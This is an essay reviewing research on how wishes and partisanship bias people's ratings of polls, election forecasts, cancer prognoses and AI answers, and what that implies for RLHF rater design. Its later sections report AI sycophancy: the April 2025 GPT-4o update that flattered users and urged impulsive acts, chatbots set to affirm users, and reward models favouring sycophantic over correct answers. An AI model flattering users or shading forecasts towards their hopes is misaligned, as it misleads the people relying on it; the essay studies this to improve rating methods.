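Many other experiments have looked for the bias by giving people partly informative good or bad news, for example about how well they did on a test, and checking whether good news changes their beliefs more. Thaler lists three such studies that found this asymmetry and five that did not. He thinks the five missed it because people in these experiments respond too little to news of any kind, and this larger error makes a modest effect of motive hard to detect. Hutmacher and colleagues report that psychologists who study the asymmetry also disagree about whether some of the positive results are statistical artefacts.

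Thaler's explanation is plausible, but it also limits what his result implies for raters. He measured the effect of motives where the evidence had no influence. A rater who reads two election forecasts usually has some evidence, such as the polls the forecasts cite, and the stronger that evidence is, the less her wishes can affect her judgment.

Little and Nunnari (2025), in *Does Partisanship or Arguing Activate Political Motivated Reasoning*, object that designs like Thaler's are unrealistic because political news seldom tells people whether the truth lies above or below their own guess. They used real American ballot propositions and a different property of Bayesian reasoning, which is that the order in which people receive information should not affect their final beliefs. Participants read reasons for or against a proposition and learned which party's members endorsed it. If party loyalty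 distorts how people read the reasons, an endorsement should have more influence when it comes before them. Endorsements that came first had no more influence, and the estimates were precise enough to rule out a substantial effect. An endorsement had more than twice the influence of a favourable reason, but people who sincerely trust their party's judgement would respond in the same way.

In a companion experiment, Little and Nunnari left out the parties and told participants to argue for or against a proposition. Among people who learned their side only after reading the information, those arguing in favour were about 7% more likely to say they would vote for the proposition than those arguing against. Among people who knew their side from the start, the difference was nearly 12%.

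These results conflict with Thaler's less than they seem to. Changing the order of information can detect a motive only if some of that information triggers it. A participant who already had strong feelings about a proposition would have had them in either order. Thaler's questions, by contrast, opened by describing the political controversy. Still, Little and Nunnari's findings suggest that a party label does little to distort the judgement of someone who is only evaluating. A paid annotator is in roughly that position, whereas a user who has spent ten minutes arguing with a chatbot about an election is more like the participants who had to take a side.

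Two studies from 2026 suggest when the bias is likely to be strong. In *Little Room for Motivated Reasoning*, Onishi (2026) studied the unexpected release of a video in Britain's Partygate scandal during a national survey. Evaluations of the government's performance fell even among supporters of the governing party, which Onishi attributes to clear evidence of serious misconduct and clear responsibility for it. *Sorting Fact from Fiction* (2026) tested how well people recognise fake news and found more motivated reasoning on complex topics than on simple ones. Cognitive ability sometimes made it worse, although Tappin and colleagues had found in *Bayesian or biased* that more analytical people came closer to the Bayesian answer. A forecast of an election several months away is complex, and no evidence available at the time can settle it.

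### Wishful predictions and likelihood judgements

Research on wishful thinking comes closer to forecasting because participants judge outcomes they don't yet know. In the classic experiment, they learn how many cards in a deck carry a mark, and have a reason to hope that the next card will or won't be marked. Their predictions lean clearly towards the outcome they want, but when they have to state a probability instead, the bias is often too small to detect. In a 2007 meta-analysis, Krizan and Windschitl found that this difference was statistically significant across studies.

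In card experiments, unlike elections, the experimenter supplies the probabilities. In *People Express More Bias in Their Predictions than in Their Likelihood Judgments*, Park, Windschitl and colleagues therefore used footage of a close basketball game and of an endurance race. They led participants to prefer one contestant, showed them most of the contest, then asked some who would win and others who was more likely to win. Logically, both questions should get the same answer, but participants chose their favourite more often when asked who would win. In one of the race experiments, the difference came from people whose favourite was the less likely winner.

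Park and colleagues think that asking for a prediction invites a hunch, while asking about likelihood directs people to the evidence. When the researchers described a co-worker asking about a football game, participants saw the prediction question as more of a request for a hunch than the likelihood question was. Experts can also make predictions that conflict with their own probability estimates, though not necessarily out of hope. Park and colleagues cite a study of oil exploration in which many specialists predicted success for wells they gave less than a 30% chance.

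This is mildly reassuring about people who state probabilities, but less so about people who rate them. Raters don't give a number of their own, and picking an answer may feel more like supporting a side than judging a likelihood. This is a conjecture, because nobody in these experiments rated someone else's forecast, but a developer could test it by asking some raters which answer is better and others which probability the evidence supports. A choice also doesn't show how strong the preference was. If a rater finds two forecasts equally sound and hope tips her very slightly towards one, she will still choose that one every time.

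Party loyalty usually comes with beliefs as well as hopes, but an experimenter can give people a reason to want any outcome by attaching money to it. In *Biased Agents, Extreme Beliefs* (Qiao, 2026), a computer selected one of two urns, X or Y, and participants judged which it was after seeing the colour of one ball drawn from it. There were two possible accounts of what the urns contained, and the same colour could point to X under one account and to Y under the other. In some rounds participants received more money if the urn was X, whatever they answered, so they had a reason to hope for X that was not evidence for it.

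The payment raised participants' stated belief in X by only 1.7 percentage points on average, but the effect varied widely between people. More than 60% of participants combined the two accounts roughly as Bayes' rule requires, and their beliefs moved by about half a point. Around 17% relied on whichever account fitted the ball best, and their beliefs moved by 8.4 points. Two election forecasts with written reasons also offer rival accounts of the same polls. If Qiao's result carries over, hope should most influence raters who adopt one account outright. Asking raters to choose the better of two answers also encourages them to do this.

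### When a side wants to hear that it is losing

People who want an outcome don't always want a forecast that it will happen. An hour before polls closed in Israel's April 2019 election, Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu released a video warning that turnout was 61% among opponents and only 42% among his party's voters, and that his party would lose unless this changed. Israelis call such an appeal a "Gevald" campaign, after a Yiddish cry of alarm.

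Yechiam and Zeif studied such messages mainly in artificial elections, in which participants voted for a colour or a shape and earned a bonus if the majority voted the same way. Before the vote that counted, they could send a forecast to others on their side. Most sent optimistic forecasts when given a neutral prompt, but most predicted defeat when asked what would happen if the recipient did not vote for their option. Yechiam and Zeif preregistered none of the six studies, which had 1,889 participants in total. The wording of the second prompt may also have encouraged pessimistic answers, so the forecasts are weak evidence that people were deliberately trying to frighten their allies into voting.

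We cannot be certain which forecast a rater will favour just from knowing her party. A campaigner for party R who worries about complacent voters might prefer a forecast that gives R a 40% chance of winning to one that gives it 65%, because the lower number is more useful for getting supporters to vote. She might do this even though she hopes and believes that R will win. This motive should be stronger in someone who plans to share the forecast than in someone who is only curious. If a developer pooled ratings from both groups, the preferences for lower and higher forecasts would partly cancel, and the average could make R's supporters look less biased than many of them are.

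### From facts to forecasts

Thaler's effect is moderate and precisely measured, and it grows with partisanship. His estimates imply a gap of about 5 points for someone who rates the two parties 10 points apart on a 100-point scale, and about 14 points for someone who gives one party 100 and the other zero. It is uncertain how much of this carries over to forecasts, because all his political questions concerned facts about the past or present. His method requires such questions, since no source can be guaranteed to tell the truth about an election that has not happened.

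Thaler's subjects also knew they would see the correct answers before they left. He arranged this to limit self-deception, and it may have reduced the bias. Qiao cites a 2022 experiment by Drobner in which people updated their beliefs optimistically when they did not expect to learn the truth soon, but even-handedly when they expected to learn it immediately. Someone who rates an election forecast months before the vote does not expect to learn the outcome soon either. On this evidence, a long wait for the outcome could make wishful ratings more common as well as harder to detect.

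Thaler's subjects may also have had a different kind of wish from people who hope a forecast comes true. On questions of fact, they favoured whatever supported their party, even when it was bad news about the world, such as a rise in crime. In separate work, he found that optimism about the world had negligible influence when politics was absent. His 9 points are therefore weak evidence of how a patient would judge a prognosis or an investor a forecast of recession, where people hope for an outcome for its own sake. Qiao cites an experiment by Engelmann and colleagues (2024) that found wishful thinking about losses but not about gains, which would make wishful thinking more likely about a frightening prognosis than about a possible windfall.

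Evidence about the future is less clear, but experiments have produced conflicting results on whether that increases wishful thinking. Engelmann and colleagues found a stronger bias when the evidence was more ambiguous. Hu and Papadokonstantaki (2025) gave people feedback about themselves and found that updating was most lopsided when people knew exactly how accurate the feedback was, and not lopsided when its accuracy was ambiguous.

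## How people judge polls, election forecasts and medical prognoses

Polls are convenient for testing whether people prefer agreeable forecasts, because researchers can change a poll's result without changing its method. *All the Best Polls Agree with Me* (Madson and Hillygus, 2019) reports two such experiments. In one, conducted in April 2017, 600 American workers on Mechanical Turk saw a graph of a supposed Gallup poll on whether immigrants from Muslim countries should have to register with the government. Some participants saw 61% in favour and 34% against, others saw the reverse, and the rest saw a near tie of 48% to 47%. The notes on method under the graph were the same in every version. Participants rated the poll's accuracy, trustworthiness and informativeness from 1 to 5, and the researchers averaged the three ratings.

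Participants trusted the poll more when most of the public seemed to agree with them. In both versions that showed a clear majority, people on the majority side rated the poll about 0.6 to 0.9 points higher on a scale of 1 to 5 than people on the minority side. When the poll showed a near tie, the two sides' ratings did not differ significantly.

The second experiment, part of a national survey of 1,448 people in October 2016, used polls of the presidential race. One version had Hillary Clinton ahead of Donald Trump by 47% to 46%, and the other had her ahead by 51% to 42%. Clinton's supporters rated the poll with the nine-point lead about three steps more credible than Trump's supporters did, but the two groups' ratings of the close poll again did not differ significantly. Madson and Hillygus left out a version with Trump far ahead because they thought participants would find it outlandish,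 so the experiment can't show how his supporters would have rated a poll that favored him.

### Expecting and wanting in poll ratings

Madson and Hillygus attribute these results to motivated reasoning and argue that their design rules out a Bayesian explanation. I don't think it does, because they recorded which candidate participants supported but not who they thought was ahead. Suppose Trump's supporters believed Clinton led by 1 point and Clinton's supporters believed she led by 7, both with a standard deviation of 4 points. Suppose everyone also thought that half of all polls were good, with a standard error of about 3 points in the lead, and half were bad, with a standard error of about 10. After seeing a poll with Clinton nine points ahead, an unbiased Clinton supporter should think there is a 67% chance that the poll is good, and an unbiased Trump supporter a 44% chance. If the poll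 had her one point ahead, the figures would be 55% for the Clinton supporter and 68% for the Trump supporter. Expectations alone can therefore produce a large gap over the lopsided poll and a smaller one over the close poll.

Stoetzer, Leemann and Traunmueller (2022), in *Learning from Polls During Electoral Campaigns*, came closer to separating the two causes by giving everyone the same starting information. Shortly before the 2020 US election, they showed 2,000 people a hundred past results from districts similar to an imaginary one. The results centred on an even split between Democrats and Republicans. Participants then saw three polls, which put one party's candidate at 51%, 54% and 58%, and estimated that candidate's support after each. Democrats moved their estimates toward the polls more when the Democrat was winning than when the Democrat was losing. When the Democrat was ahead,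 Republicans moved their estimates less than Democrats did.

This is better evidence that wishes matter, since both parties' supporters had seen the same past results. The evidence is imperfect because even before the first poll, each side put its own candidate a point or two higher than the other side did. Participants may have drawn on what they knew about real elections, or their hopes may also have affected how they read the past results.

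A reader can resist an unwelcome poll by regarding it as imprecise or by holding on to her earlier estimate. Stoetzer and colleagues used a statistical model to distinguish the two, and found that partisans mainly held on to their earlier estimates. This seems to conflict with Madson and Hillygus, whose participants rated unwelcome polls lower. But Stoetzer and colleagues inferred what people thought of the polls from how their estimates moved, whereas Madson and Hillygus asked them, and someone may call a poll untrustworthy but still adjust her estimate towards it. Madson and Hillygus's result is the more worrying of the two, and it is also more relevant to RLHF, which uses only the ratings.

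Expectations are fairly easy to change. In an earlier experiment with 1,388 people and two imaginary parties, Stoetzer and colleagues found that participants weighted a new poll about three times as heavily as an equal amount of earlier information. With that weighting, someone who expected 67% and then saw a poll at 51% would revise her estimate to about 55%. Raters who follow the polls should therefore come to expect similar results, even if they still want different outcomes.

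### Choosing between two equally good polls

Kuru, Traugott and Pasek (2016), in *If my candidate is behind, the poll must be biased*, showed 299 people a news story about two polls of equal quality, with comparable samples, response rates and margins of error. One had Clinton ahead by 49% to 43%, and the other had Trump ahead by the same margin. Participants were asked which poll was more accurate, a pairwise comparison like those raters make between answers in RLHF. 70% said the two were equally accurate, and the others nearly always chose the poll that favoured their own party.

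That 70% of participants found no difference between the polls is more reassuring than the headline suggests. Even an unbiased rater with a weak expectation about the race would have had reason to pick the poll that matched it, as with two contradictory news reports. Most participants seem instead to have compared the polls' methods and correctly found no difference. The experiment can't show whether the minority who picked a poll expected their candidate to be ahead or only wanted it.

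Kuru and colleagues gave another 320 people a story about two polls of unequal quality. One had a large, nationally representative sample and a high response rate, and the other was an online poll of whoever happened to take part. The story quoted an expert who explained why the first was more likely to be accurate. When the better poll had Trump ahead, Republicans acknowledged that it was better, but Democrats on average rated the two as equally accurate. When the better poll had Clinton ahead, the pattern reversed. Unwelcome evidence still had some effect, since partisans did not on average prefer the worse poll. An unbiased rater with a firm expectation could also rate the polls as equally accurate, if the better poll's less likely result roughly offset its better method.

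Kuru and colleagues concluded in 2016 that most partisans interpret the world through their existing beliefs, whatever the evidence. Their later journal article, *When polls disagree*, supports a milder conclusion, because partisan bias shrank when the polls visibly differed in quality. The University of Michigan's *Voters agree with polls that favor their candidates* (2019) adds that the experiment had more than 900 participants. More educated people were better at identifying the high-quality poll, while less educated people became less biased when quality varied. AI forecasts rarely come with anything as easy to compare as a sample size, so people rating two election forecasts are more often in the position of the first 299 people, but without the assurance that the methods are equal.

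### What a forced choice does to the undecided

Many comparison forms make raters choose one answer even if they see no difference. Suppose 100 raters compare the forecasts that give party R a 65% and a 40% chance of winning. Sixty support R and forty oppose it. As with the polls, 70% of each group think the forecasts are equally good, and to keep the sums simple, everyone else chooses the one that favours their side. That gives 18 votes for 65%, 12 votes for 40% and 70 ties. The effect on training depends on what happens to the ties:

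| Treatment of the 70 undecided raters | Share for the 65% forecast | Difference in reward |
|---|---|---|
| They can declare a tie, which counts as half a vote for each forecast | 53% | 0.12 |
| They have to choose, and toss a coin | 53% on average | 0.12 |
| They have to choose, and follow their party | 60% | 0.41 |
| They can declare a tie, but the developer discards ties | 60% | 0.41 |

The Bradley–Terry formula gives the differences in reward. If the undecided raters follow their party, the difference is more than three times as large as it would be if they chose at random. They need not be strongly partisan to do this, since a slight preference is enough to break a tie.

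A tie button does not help if the developer discards the ties. The remaining 30 votes split 18 to 12, which is the same 60% as when everyone votes with their party. The reward model has to learn from the ties too, because they record the judgement that the forecasts are equally good. Careless raters may press the button to save effort, so a developer could include some pairs in which one answer contains an obvious error, and give less weight to raters who call those pairs ties.

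### High numbers and suspect motives

A poll measures support, while a forecast states a probability, and people sometimes confuse the two. *The Effects of Forecasts on the Accuracy and Precision of Expectations* compares how forecasts of vote shares and forecasts of probabilities affect voters. Forecasts of vote shares consistently made people's expectations of vote shares more accurate. Forecasts of probabilities sometimes made those expectations less accurate than no forecast at all, but they helped people predict which candidates would reach a second round. Some raters may likewise read a 65% chance of winning as a prediction of a landslide, and judge the forecast on that basis.

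People may also prefer the larger of two probabilities, whatever the event. Marginal Revolution's *Observers expect forecasters to show high confidence* (2015) quotes the summary of a study in which Bagchi and Ince compared forecasts such as a 70% and a 30% chance that a team would win. People judged the higher forecast more accurate, and thought the forecaster who gave it was more confident and more trustworthy and had done a deeper analysis. Bagchi and Ince argue that people judge a forecast by how strongly it predicts the event it names, and overlook that a 30% chance of winning is a 70% chance of not winning. A preference for decisive forecasts can't explain the result, since 70% and 30% are equally far from 50%.

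A neutral rater might therefore choose 65% over 40% just because it is higher. A developer could test for this by asking for the chance that R will fail to win, so that the same two forecasts become 35% and 60%. Raters who like high numbers would now choose 60%, which is the worse forecast for R, while raters who hope that R will win would choose 35%. This test distinguishes a preference for high numbers from a hope or expectation that R will win, but it doesn't distinguish the hope from the expectation.

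An unwelcome forecast can also make the forecaster look partisan. Stavrova (2019), in *Social Perception of Forecasters*, told 296 Dutch students about a legal expert who predicted the result of a coming referendum on a surveillance law. Half read that he expected the law to take effect and half that he expected voters to block it. On a scale from 1 (opposed to the law) to 9 (in favour), the first group placed the expert's own view at 5.8 on average and the second group at 3.6. The first group also thought he was more right-wing, though all either group knew about his politics was his forecast.

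In a second experiment, 198 Americans judged people who predicted or did not predict 28 events. They inferred wishes from predictions most strongly where people disagree about what is desirable, as with elections, and least where nearly everyone wants the same thing, as with an end to international terrorism. The inference was also stronger for events where the participants' own hopes and expectations were correlated. Participants seem to have had a reasonable idea of when forecasts reflect wishes, but they applied it even when they had better information. In a third experiment, 192 people read about Jack, who supports a political party and approves of its programme. When Jack rated his party's chances as very slim rather than very good, they rated his desire for it to win lower (7.2 against 8.0 out of 9) and thought he was less likely to vote for it.

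Suspicion of forecasters is sometimes justified. Bizzotto models a forecaster who prefers one side of a referendum and must weigh influencing the vote against keeping a reputation for honesty, and finds support for the model's predictions in forecasts about Brexit. But a fair-minded supporter of R who reads a 40% forecast as a sign of hostility to her party should also read 65% as a sign of sympathy for it, and discount both. If she discounts only the 40% forecast, she will rate it lower and sincerely believe she is penalising bias. Stavrova did not test this, because her participants judged the forecasters' wishes rather than the quality of their forecasts, and all the forecasters were human. This one-sided discounting would matter most where a developer's guidelines tell annotators to mark down political bias, since an annotator could follow them and still favour the forecast she likes.

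### Prognoses and bad news

Medical studies provide evidence about hopes unrelated to party politics. In *Patient Perception of Physician Compassion*, Tanco, Rhondali and colleagues (2015) showed 100 patients with advanced cancer two videos of about four minutes each. In both, an actor playing a physician talked to a patient with advanced cancer who had already had several kinds of chemotherapy and was not a good candidate for more. One physician explained that there were no further treatment options. The other added vague remarks about possible future treatments, such as saying that more might be considered if her condition improved. Both made five empathetic statements and used the same body language. Two actors swapped roles between versions, and the order of the videos varied at random.

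Patients thought the more optimistic physician was more compassionate. On a scale from 0 (best) to 50 (worst), the median score was 15 for the more optimistic physician and 23 for the less optimistic one. More patients also considered the more optimistic physician trustworthy (63 against 39) and able (73 against 50). Overall, 57 patients preferred the more optimistic physician, 22 preferred the less optimistic one, and 21 had no preference.

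If the researchers had made the 21 undecided patients choose, the optimistic physician's share could have been anywhere from 57% to 78%. Those patients might have chosen based on the order of the physicians instead of their message, because patients also tended to prefer whichever physician they saw second. Since the order was random, this tendency would have added noise to the result but not bias. Developers can also randomise the order of answers to keep it from biasing their results, but that doesn't help when raters break ties by picking the answer they hope is true.

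Neither physician gave a probability, and the optimistic one may have said nothing false, since the extra treatment depended on the patient improving. The two messages differed in emphasis, much as two election forecasters can cite the same facts but weigh them differently. The trial shows that a more hopeful message gets better ratings when manner is held constant, but not whether patients favoured it because they wanted such news or because it matched what they already believed about treatment.

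Many patients do have hopeful beliefs. Weeks, Catalano and colleagues (2012), in *Patients’ Expectations about Effects of Chemotherapy for Advanced Cancer*, surveyed 1,193 Americans who had received chemotherapy for lung or colorectal cancer that had already spread when doctors found it. Chemotherapy can prolong life in such cases but does not cure the disease. Yet 69% of the lung cancer patients and 81% of the colorectal cancer patients did not answer that a cure was "not at all likely". More recently, *Clinicians’ and Advanced Cancer Patients’ Estimates of Treatment Efficacy and Toxicity* reported that 74% of Spanish patients had a mistaken view of their chances of cure.

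Weeks and colleagues also asked patients how often their doctors listened carefully, explained things clearly, gave enough information, encouraged questions and showed respect. Patients who gave their doctors perfect scores were more often mistaken about a cure. Among lung cancer patients, 74% of those who gave a perfect score were mistaken, against 61% of those who gave a score below 80 out of 100. For colorectal cancer, the figures were 85% and 72%. After adjusting for differences between patients, the odds of being mistaken were 1.9 times as high among those who gave perfect scores.

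Weeks and colleagues suggest that patients see doctors as better communicators when they present chemotherapy more optimistically. That is consistent with the videos, but the survey alone can't establish it, because nobody recorded what the doctors said. Cheerful patients might rate their doctors highly and also ignore what their doctors tell them. Some patients may have understood the truth but preferred not to say it to a telephone interviewer. Frankness also doesn't always lower a patient's opinion of the doctor. In another American study, of 590 people with advanced cancer, those who recalled a doctor telling them how long they might live were as likely as the rest to report a strong relationship with their doctor.

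A game of chance most clearly separates the effect of wanting an outcome from the effect of expecting it. *Shooting the Messenger* (John, Blunden and Liu, 2019) reports eleven experiments on how people regard those who bring bad news. In one, according to Ladders' *This study just proved how true this old and popular saying really is*, participants could win $2 in a draw from a hat, and someone who had not made the draw told them the result. Losers liked the messenger much less than winners did. Chance decided who won, so winners and losers had no reason to expect different results beforehand, and the messenger could not have affected the outcome.

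In another experiment, people disliked the messenger more when the bad news was unexpected, so a forecast that is both unwanted and surprising may get the worst ratings. John and colleagues also found that people who disliked the messenger more tended to believe, mistakenly, that the messenger had bad motives. In a scenario about skin biopsies, people who received a cancer diagnosis were more inclined to think that the doctor had wanted them to be ill. As with Stavrova's forecasters, people inferred what the messenger wanted from the news itself. But they were rating how likeable the messenger was, and someone can dislike a messenger and still believe the message. The game is relevant to forecasts only if raters let dislike influence their judgement of accuracy, as the cancer patients seem to have done when they rated the less optimistic physician as less able.

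### Rating kindness separately

I think raters are right to reward a considerate answer when a frightened patient asks an AI model about her prognosis. But that justifies rewarding the way the answer presents a probability, not a change in the probability itself. A model can tell a patient well or badly that she has a 40% chance of surviving five years. Raising the figure to 65% does not make the answer kinder if she then makes decisions about treatment, work or family that she would not have made at 40%. In the videos, patients saw less compassion in a physician who was no less empathetic in manner, so an overall rating can't be relied on to separate the presentation from the probability.

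The obvious solution is a form with separate questions about kindness and accuracy. Some evidence suggests that people can tell related qualities apart. *Development and Validation of a Tool to Measure Patient Assessment* presents a five-question measure of clinicians' compassion that correlated only moderately with patients' ratings of communication and overall satisfaction. Specific questions may help further. *Machine Learning to Identify Physician Actions Associated with Patient Experience of Compassion*, a survey of 1,025 emergency patients, found that careful listening was the behaviour most strongly associated with compassion. A form for AI answers could similarly include a question about whether the answer dealt with the user's stated worry, which is harder to confuse with good news than a general question about warmth.

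However, people may give much the same judgement in answer to two separate questions. In *Understanding the impact of persuasion techniques in climate change mis- and disinformation*, participants rated how far they agreed with statements and how persuasive they found them. True statements averaged 4.5 for agreement and 4.4 for persuasiveness, while false ones averaged 3.3 and 3.4. People who like a forecast may similarly rate it highly for both accuracy and kindness, in which case the second rating adds little information.

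A safer method is to ask raters which answer is kinder only when both state the same probability. If both give the patient a 40% chance, her hopes and expectations about that figure apply equally to both and don't affect the comparison. Hiding the number would be less effective because the surrounding text usually reveals it. Other raters could judge accuracy by reading the evidence, without seeing either answer, and estimating the probability themselves. The developer would also have to keep the number fixed while training the model's wording. Otherwise, training for gentler wording might also push the model towards higher probabilities, which may fit gentle phrases more naturally.

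Gentle wording can still mislead. After reading a sympathetic paragraph about a 10% chance of recovery, a reader may believe that recovery is likely, much as most of the patients in the survey did not rule out a cure. Raters should therefore also record on the form, from memory, what chance they think was stated in the answer.

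## How people rate AI answers that agree with them

A chatbot writes its reply for the person who asked, whereas a poll shows everyone the same figures. Suppose a supporter of party R asks an AI model about the election, and the model gives R a 65% chance of winning and adds that she has clearly followed the campaign closely. If she rates the reply, she may like both the forecast and the compliment. A paid annotator who supports R may like the forecast as much as she does, and one who opposes R may dislike it, but neither annotator receives the compliment.

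Users' ratings can push a model towards agreeing with whoever is asking, whereas annotators' ratings can push it towards the outcomes that annotators as a group expect or want, regardless of who is asking, unless they try to judge the reply as the user would. When an annotator shares the user's politics, both pressures favour the same answer, so we can't tell from her rating which one influenced it.

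### Users rating replies to themselves

Rathje, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*, ran three experiments in which 3,285 people talked to chatbots, mostly about divisive political issues. Hedrih (2026) describes the set-up in *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people’s perceptions that they are “better than average”*. In the first experiment, 1,083 Americans talked briefly with OpenAI's GPT-4o. The researchers told it to affirm one group's views on gun control and challenge another's, and gave it no instruction for a third group. A fourth group talked about cats and dogs. The second experiment (1,019 people) used GPT-5 and moved on to abortion, immigration and universal healthcare, and the third (1,183 people) added Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini.

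People enjoyed the agreeing chatbots more than the disagreeing ones and more often chose to talk to them. They also thought the agreeing chatbots were unbiased and the disagreeing ones highly biased, although the researchers had set each chatbot to agree or disagree with whatever the participant believed. A user who sees the chatbots this way will give a thumbs-up or thumbs-down based on how fair an answer seems to her, without feeling that she is rewarding flattery.

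In *What Research Says About 'AI Sycophancy'*, Iyer (2025) reports that conversations with an agreeing chatbot also raised people's certainty by about 4 percentage points and made their attitudes 2.7 points more extreme. Disagreeing chatbots lowered both, reducing extremity by 2.3 points. If agreeable forecasts have the same effect, a user who expects R to win will become a little more certain after each one, and a forecast that R will lose will then seem less credible to her. But these changes were small, and they came from chatbots that the researchers had told to agree. GPT-4o without instructions did not make attitudes significantly more extreme.

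In the third experiment, some chatbots supplied facts for one side, while others only validated or disputed what people said. One-sided facts accounted for most of the change in people's attitudes, but validation accounted for their enjoyment. A thumbs-up may therefore depend more on whether a reply agrees with the user than on the evidence in it. Agreement and evidence are harder to separate in an election forecast, because the 65% figure is also validation to someone who has just said that R will win.

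Gun control has no correct answer, so these experiments can't show whether people prefer a worse one. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) came closer by using disputes from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly, choosing cases in which the forum had answered yes. In two experiments, 1,605 participants imagined being the person judged to be in the wrong, without knowing about the verdict, and read a reply that either affirmed what that person had done or sided with the forum. In a third experiment, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives in an eight-turn chat with an affirming or a critical model.

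Participants rated the affirming replies as higher quality in all three experiments, by 0.64, 0.90 and 0.46 points on a seven-point scale. In the first and third experiments, they also trusted the affirming model's competence 6% to 8% more and its integrity 6% to 9% more, and were 13% more inclined to use it again. Many described affirming models as "objective", "fair" or "honest".

People who only imagined being the user liked affirmation at least as much as people discussing their own conflicts, though the experiments differ too much to compare the effect sizes closely. Still, guidelines that ask annotators to put themselves in the user's place might lead them to adopt the user's preference for agreement as well as the user's point of view.

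In the first experiment, Cheng and colleagues also varied whether the reply sounded warm and human or neutral and machine-like. Tone had no significant effect on quality ratings and did not shrink the advantage of affirming replies. This gives developers little reason to expect that kind wording will protect an unwelcome forecast from poor ratings.

The experiments had no neutral reply because people tended to read even neutral replies as affirming, so it is unclear whether they rated affirming replies higher or critical replies lower. This hardly matters for RLHF, where only the difference between two answers counts. The more serious limitation is that a forum's verdict on someone's behaviour is an opinion, even if widely shared, whereas an election forecast is about an event that will or won't happen.

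The impression of bias can lower ratings by itself. In *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026), 2,144 Americans talked to ChatGPT while it tried to correct an economic misconception they held. Some first read a warning that ChatGPT was biased against their party. The strongest version included a photograph of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, with a politician from the other side. After that warning, agreement with the misconception fell by 0.86 points on a scale from 0 to 4, compared with 1.20 points without it, a 28% smaller drop. People who saw the warning also found the chatbot less persuasive, trusted AI chatbots less and were less willing to repeat the exercise, although ChatGPT had the same instructions in every group.

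Together with the results of Rathje and colleagues, this finding suggests a loop in which an unwelcome forecast makes a model look biased, and users then rate its later answers lower, including those they would otherwise have accepted. Neither experiment tested the whole loop.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-known case of user ratings backfiring in a widely used model is an update to GPT-4o, which OpenAI described in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). The company trains its models on several reward signals. For this update, it added one based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT, and also changed how the model used memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. The updated model flattered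 people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively.

OpenAI finished releasing the update on Friday 25 April. By Sunday it had seen enough of the model's behaviour to change its standing instructions, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. Because OpenAI withdrew the whole update, the episode doesn't show how much the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings contributed to the problem. OpenAI wrote only that user feedback can favour more agreeable responses and had probably amplified the model's shift towards them. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, it admitted that it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

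OpenAI's checks before the release had missed the problem partly because they relied on the same kind of approval. A small number of users tried the new model and seemed to like it. The standard evaluations generally looked good too, but none of the evaluations OpenAI used to decide on releases measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway, a decision it later called wrong.

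Flattery on this scale was obvious within days, but a model that moved its election forecasts five or ten points towards each user's hopes would be much harder to catch. Each user would see only her own forecast, which would look reasonable. To notice the shift, she would have to compare her forecast with those given to supporters of other parties.

### Annotators and what they reward

Sharma, Tong and colleagues analysed existing preference data in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023) and found that, other things being equal, paid raters were more likely to prefer a response that matched the user's views. Both people and reward models also chose convincingly written sycophantic answers over correct ones "a non-negligible fraction of the time". The AI models from that study are obsolete, but people's preferences have probably changed much less.

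That finding rests on preference data from paid crowdworkers who chatted with a model and picked the better of two replies to their own messages. Because the raters were also the users, a reply that matched the user's views generally matched the rater's too. The finding therefore does not establish how annotators rate replies to other people's questions.

Much of the research on sycophancy has left out raters. In *Sycophancy Claims About Language Models*, Batzner, Stocker and colleagues (2025) identified five approaches to measuring sycophancy, such as telling a model about the user's background or asking "Are you sure?" after a correct answer. None of the studies they reviewed explicitly measured how people perceive the sycophantic answers. This omission matters because a model that drops a correct answer when questioned may irritate people instead of pleasing them, so the behavior is not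 evidence that raters reward agreement. Batzner and colleagues suggest a more modest name, such as "agreeableness bias", when a study hasn't measured people's perceptions. The experiments by Rathje and by Cheng and colleagues have since filled part of this gap for users.

The best evidence on annotators comes from Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*. They recruited 7,434 Americans to rate AI answers to questions adapted from other people's Reddit posts, on 20 divisive issues such as abortion, gun control and immigration. Participants stated their own position on an issue and then rated their approval of one answer, without knowing which model had produced it or how. The answers included three kinds that GPT-5.4 was instructed to write: one from each side's perspective, and a balanced one with a short paragraph for each side. The researchers converted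 approval from a five-point scale to a scale from 0 to 1, so each original step equals 0.25.

| Answer | Approval from the more conservative side | Approval from the more liberal side |
|---|---|---|
| Written from the conservative side | 0.74 | 0.48 |
| Balanced | 0.68 | 0.69 |
| Written from the liberal side | 0.47 | 0.75 |

These raters had not asked the questions and nobody was flattering them, but they approved of answers from their own side by about one full step more than answers from the other side. Sharing the politics of an answer is therefore enough to raise its rating. The gap is 27% of the whole scale, larger than the 8% to 15% by which affirming replies beat critical ones in the experiments on personal conflicts. The subjects are too different for a proper comparison, but nothing here suggests that annotators are more neutral than users. A researcher would need to have both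 groups rate the same replies to find out which rewards agreement more.

Participants rated balanced answers only about a quarter of a step lower than answers from their own side. When they judged whether an answer was fair instead of whether they approved of it, the average drop was 2% or less. Approval fell more on some issues, however. On abortion, the conservative side's approval fell by 26% when the answer gave both views, and on moving police funding to social services, the liberal side's fell by 14%. One participant rejected a balanced answer about school vouchers, saying the issue did not have two sides.

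A forecast can't be balanced in quite this way, because even if it presents both parties' arguments, it has to give one number for R's chance of winning, and 50% is no more neutral than 40% if the evidence supports 40%. Stray and colleagues also deliberately chose issues that depend on values, where approving of one's own side is not a mistake. Raters may restrain themselves more when they believe a question has a true answer, although the experiments with polls suggest that this restraint is far from complete.

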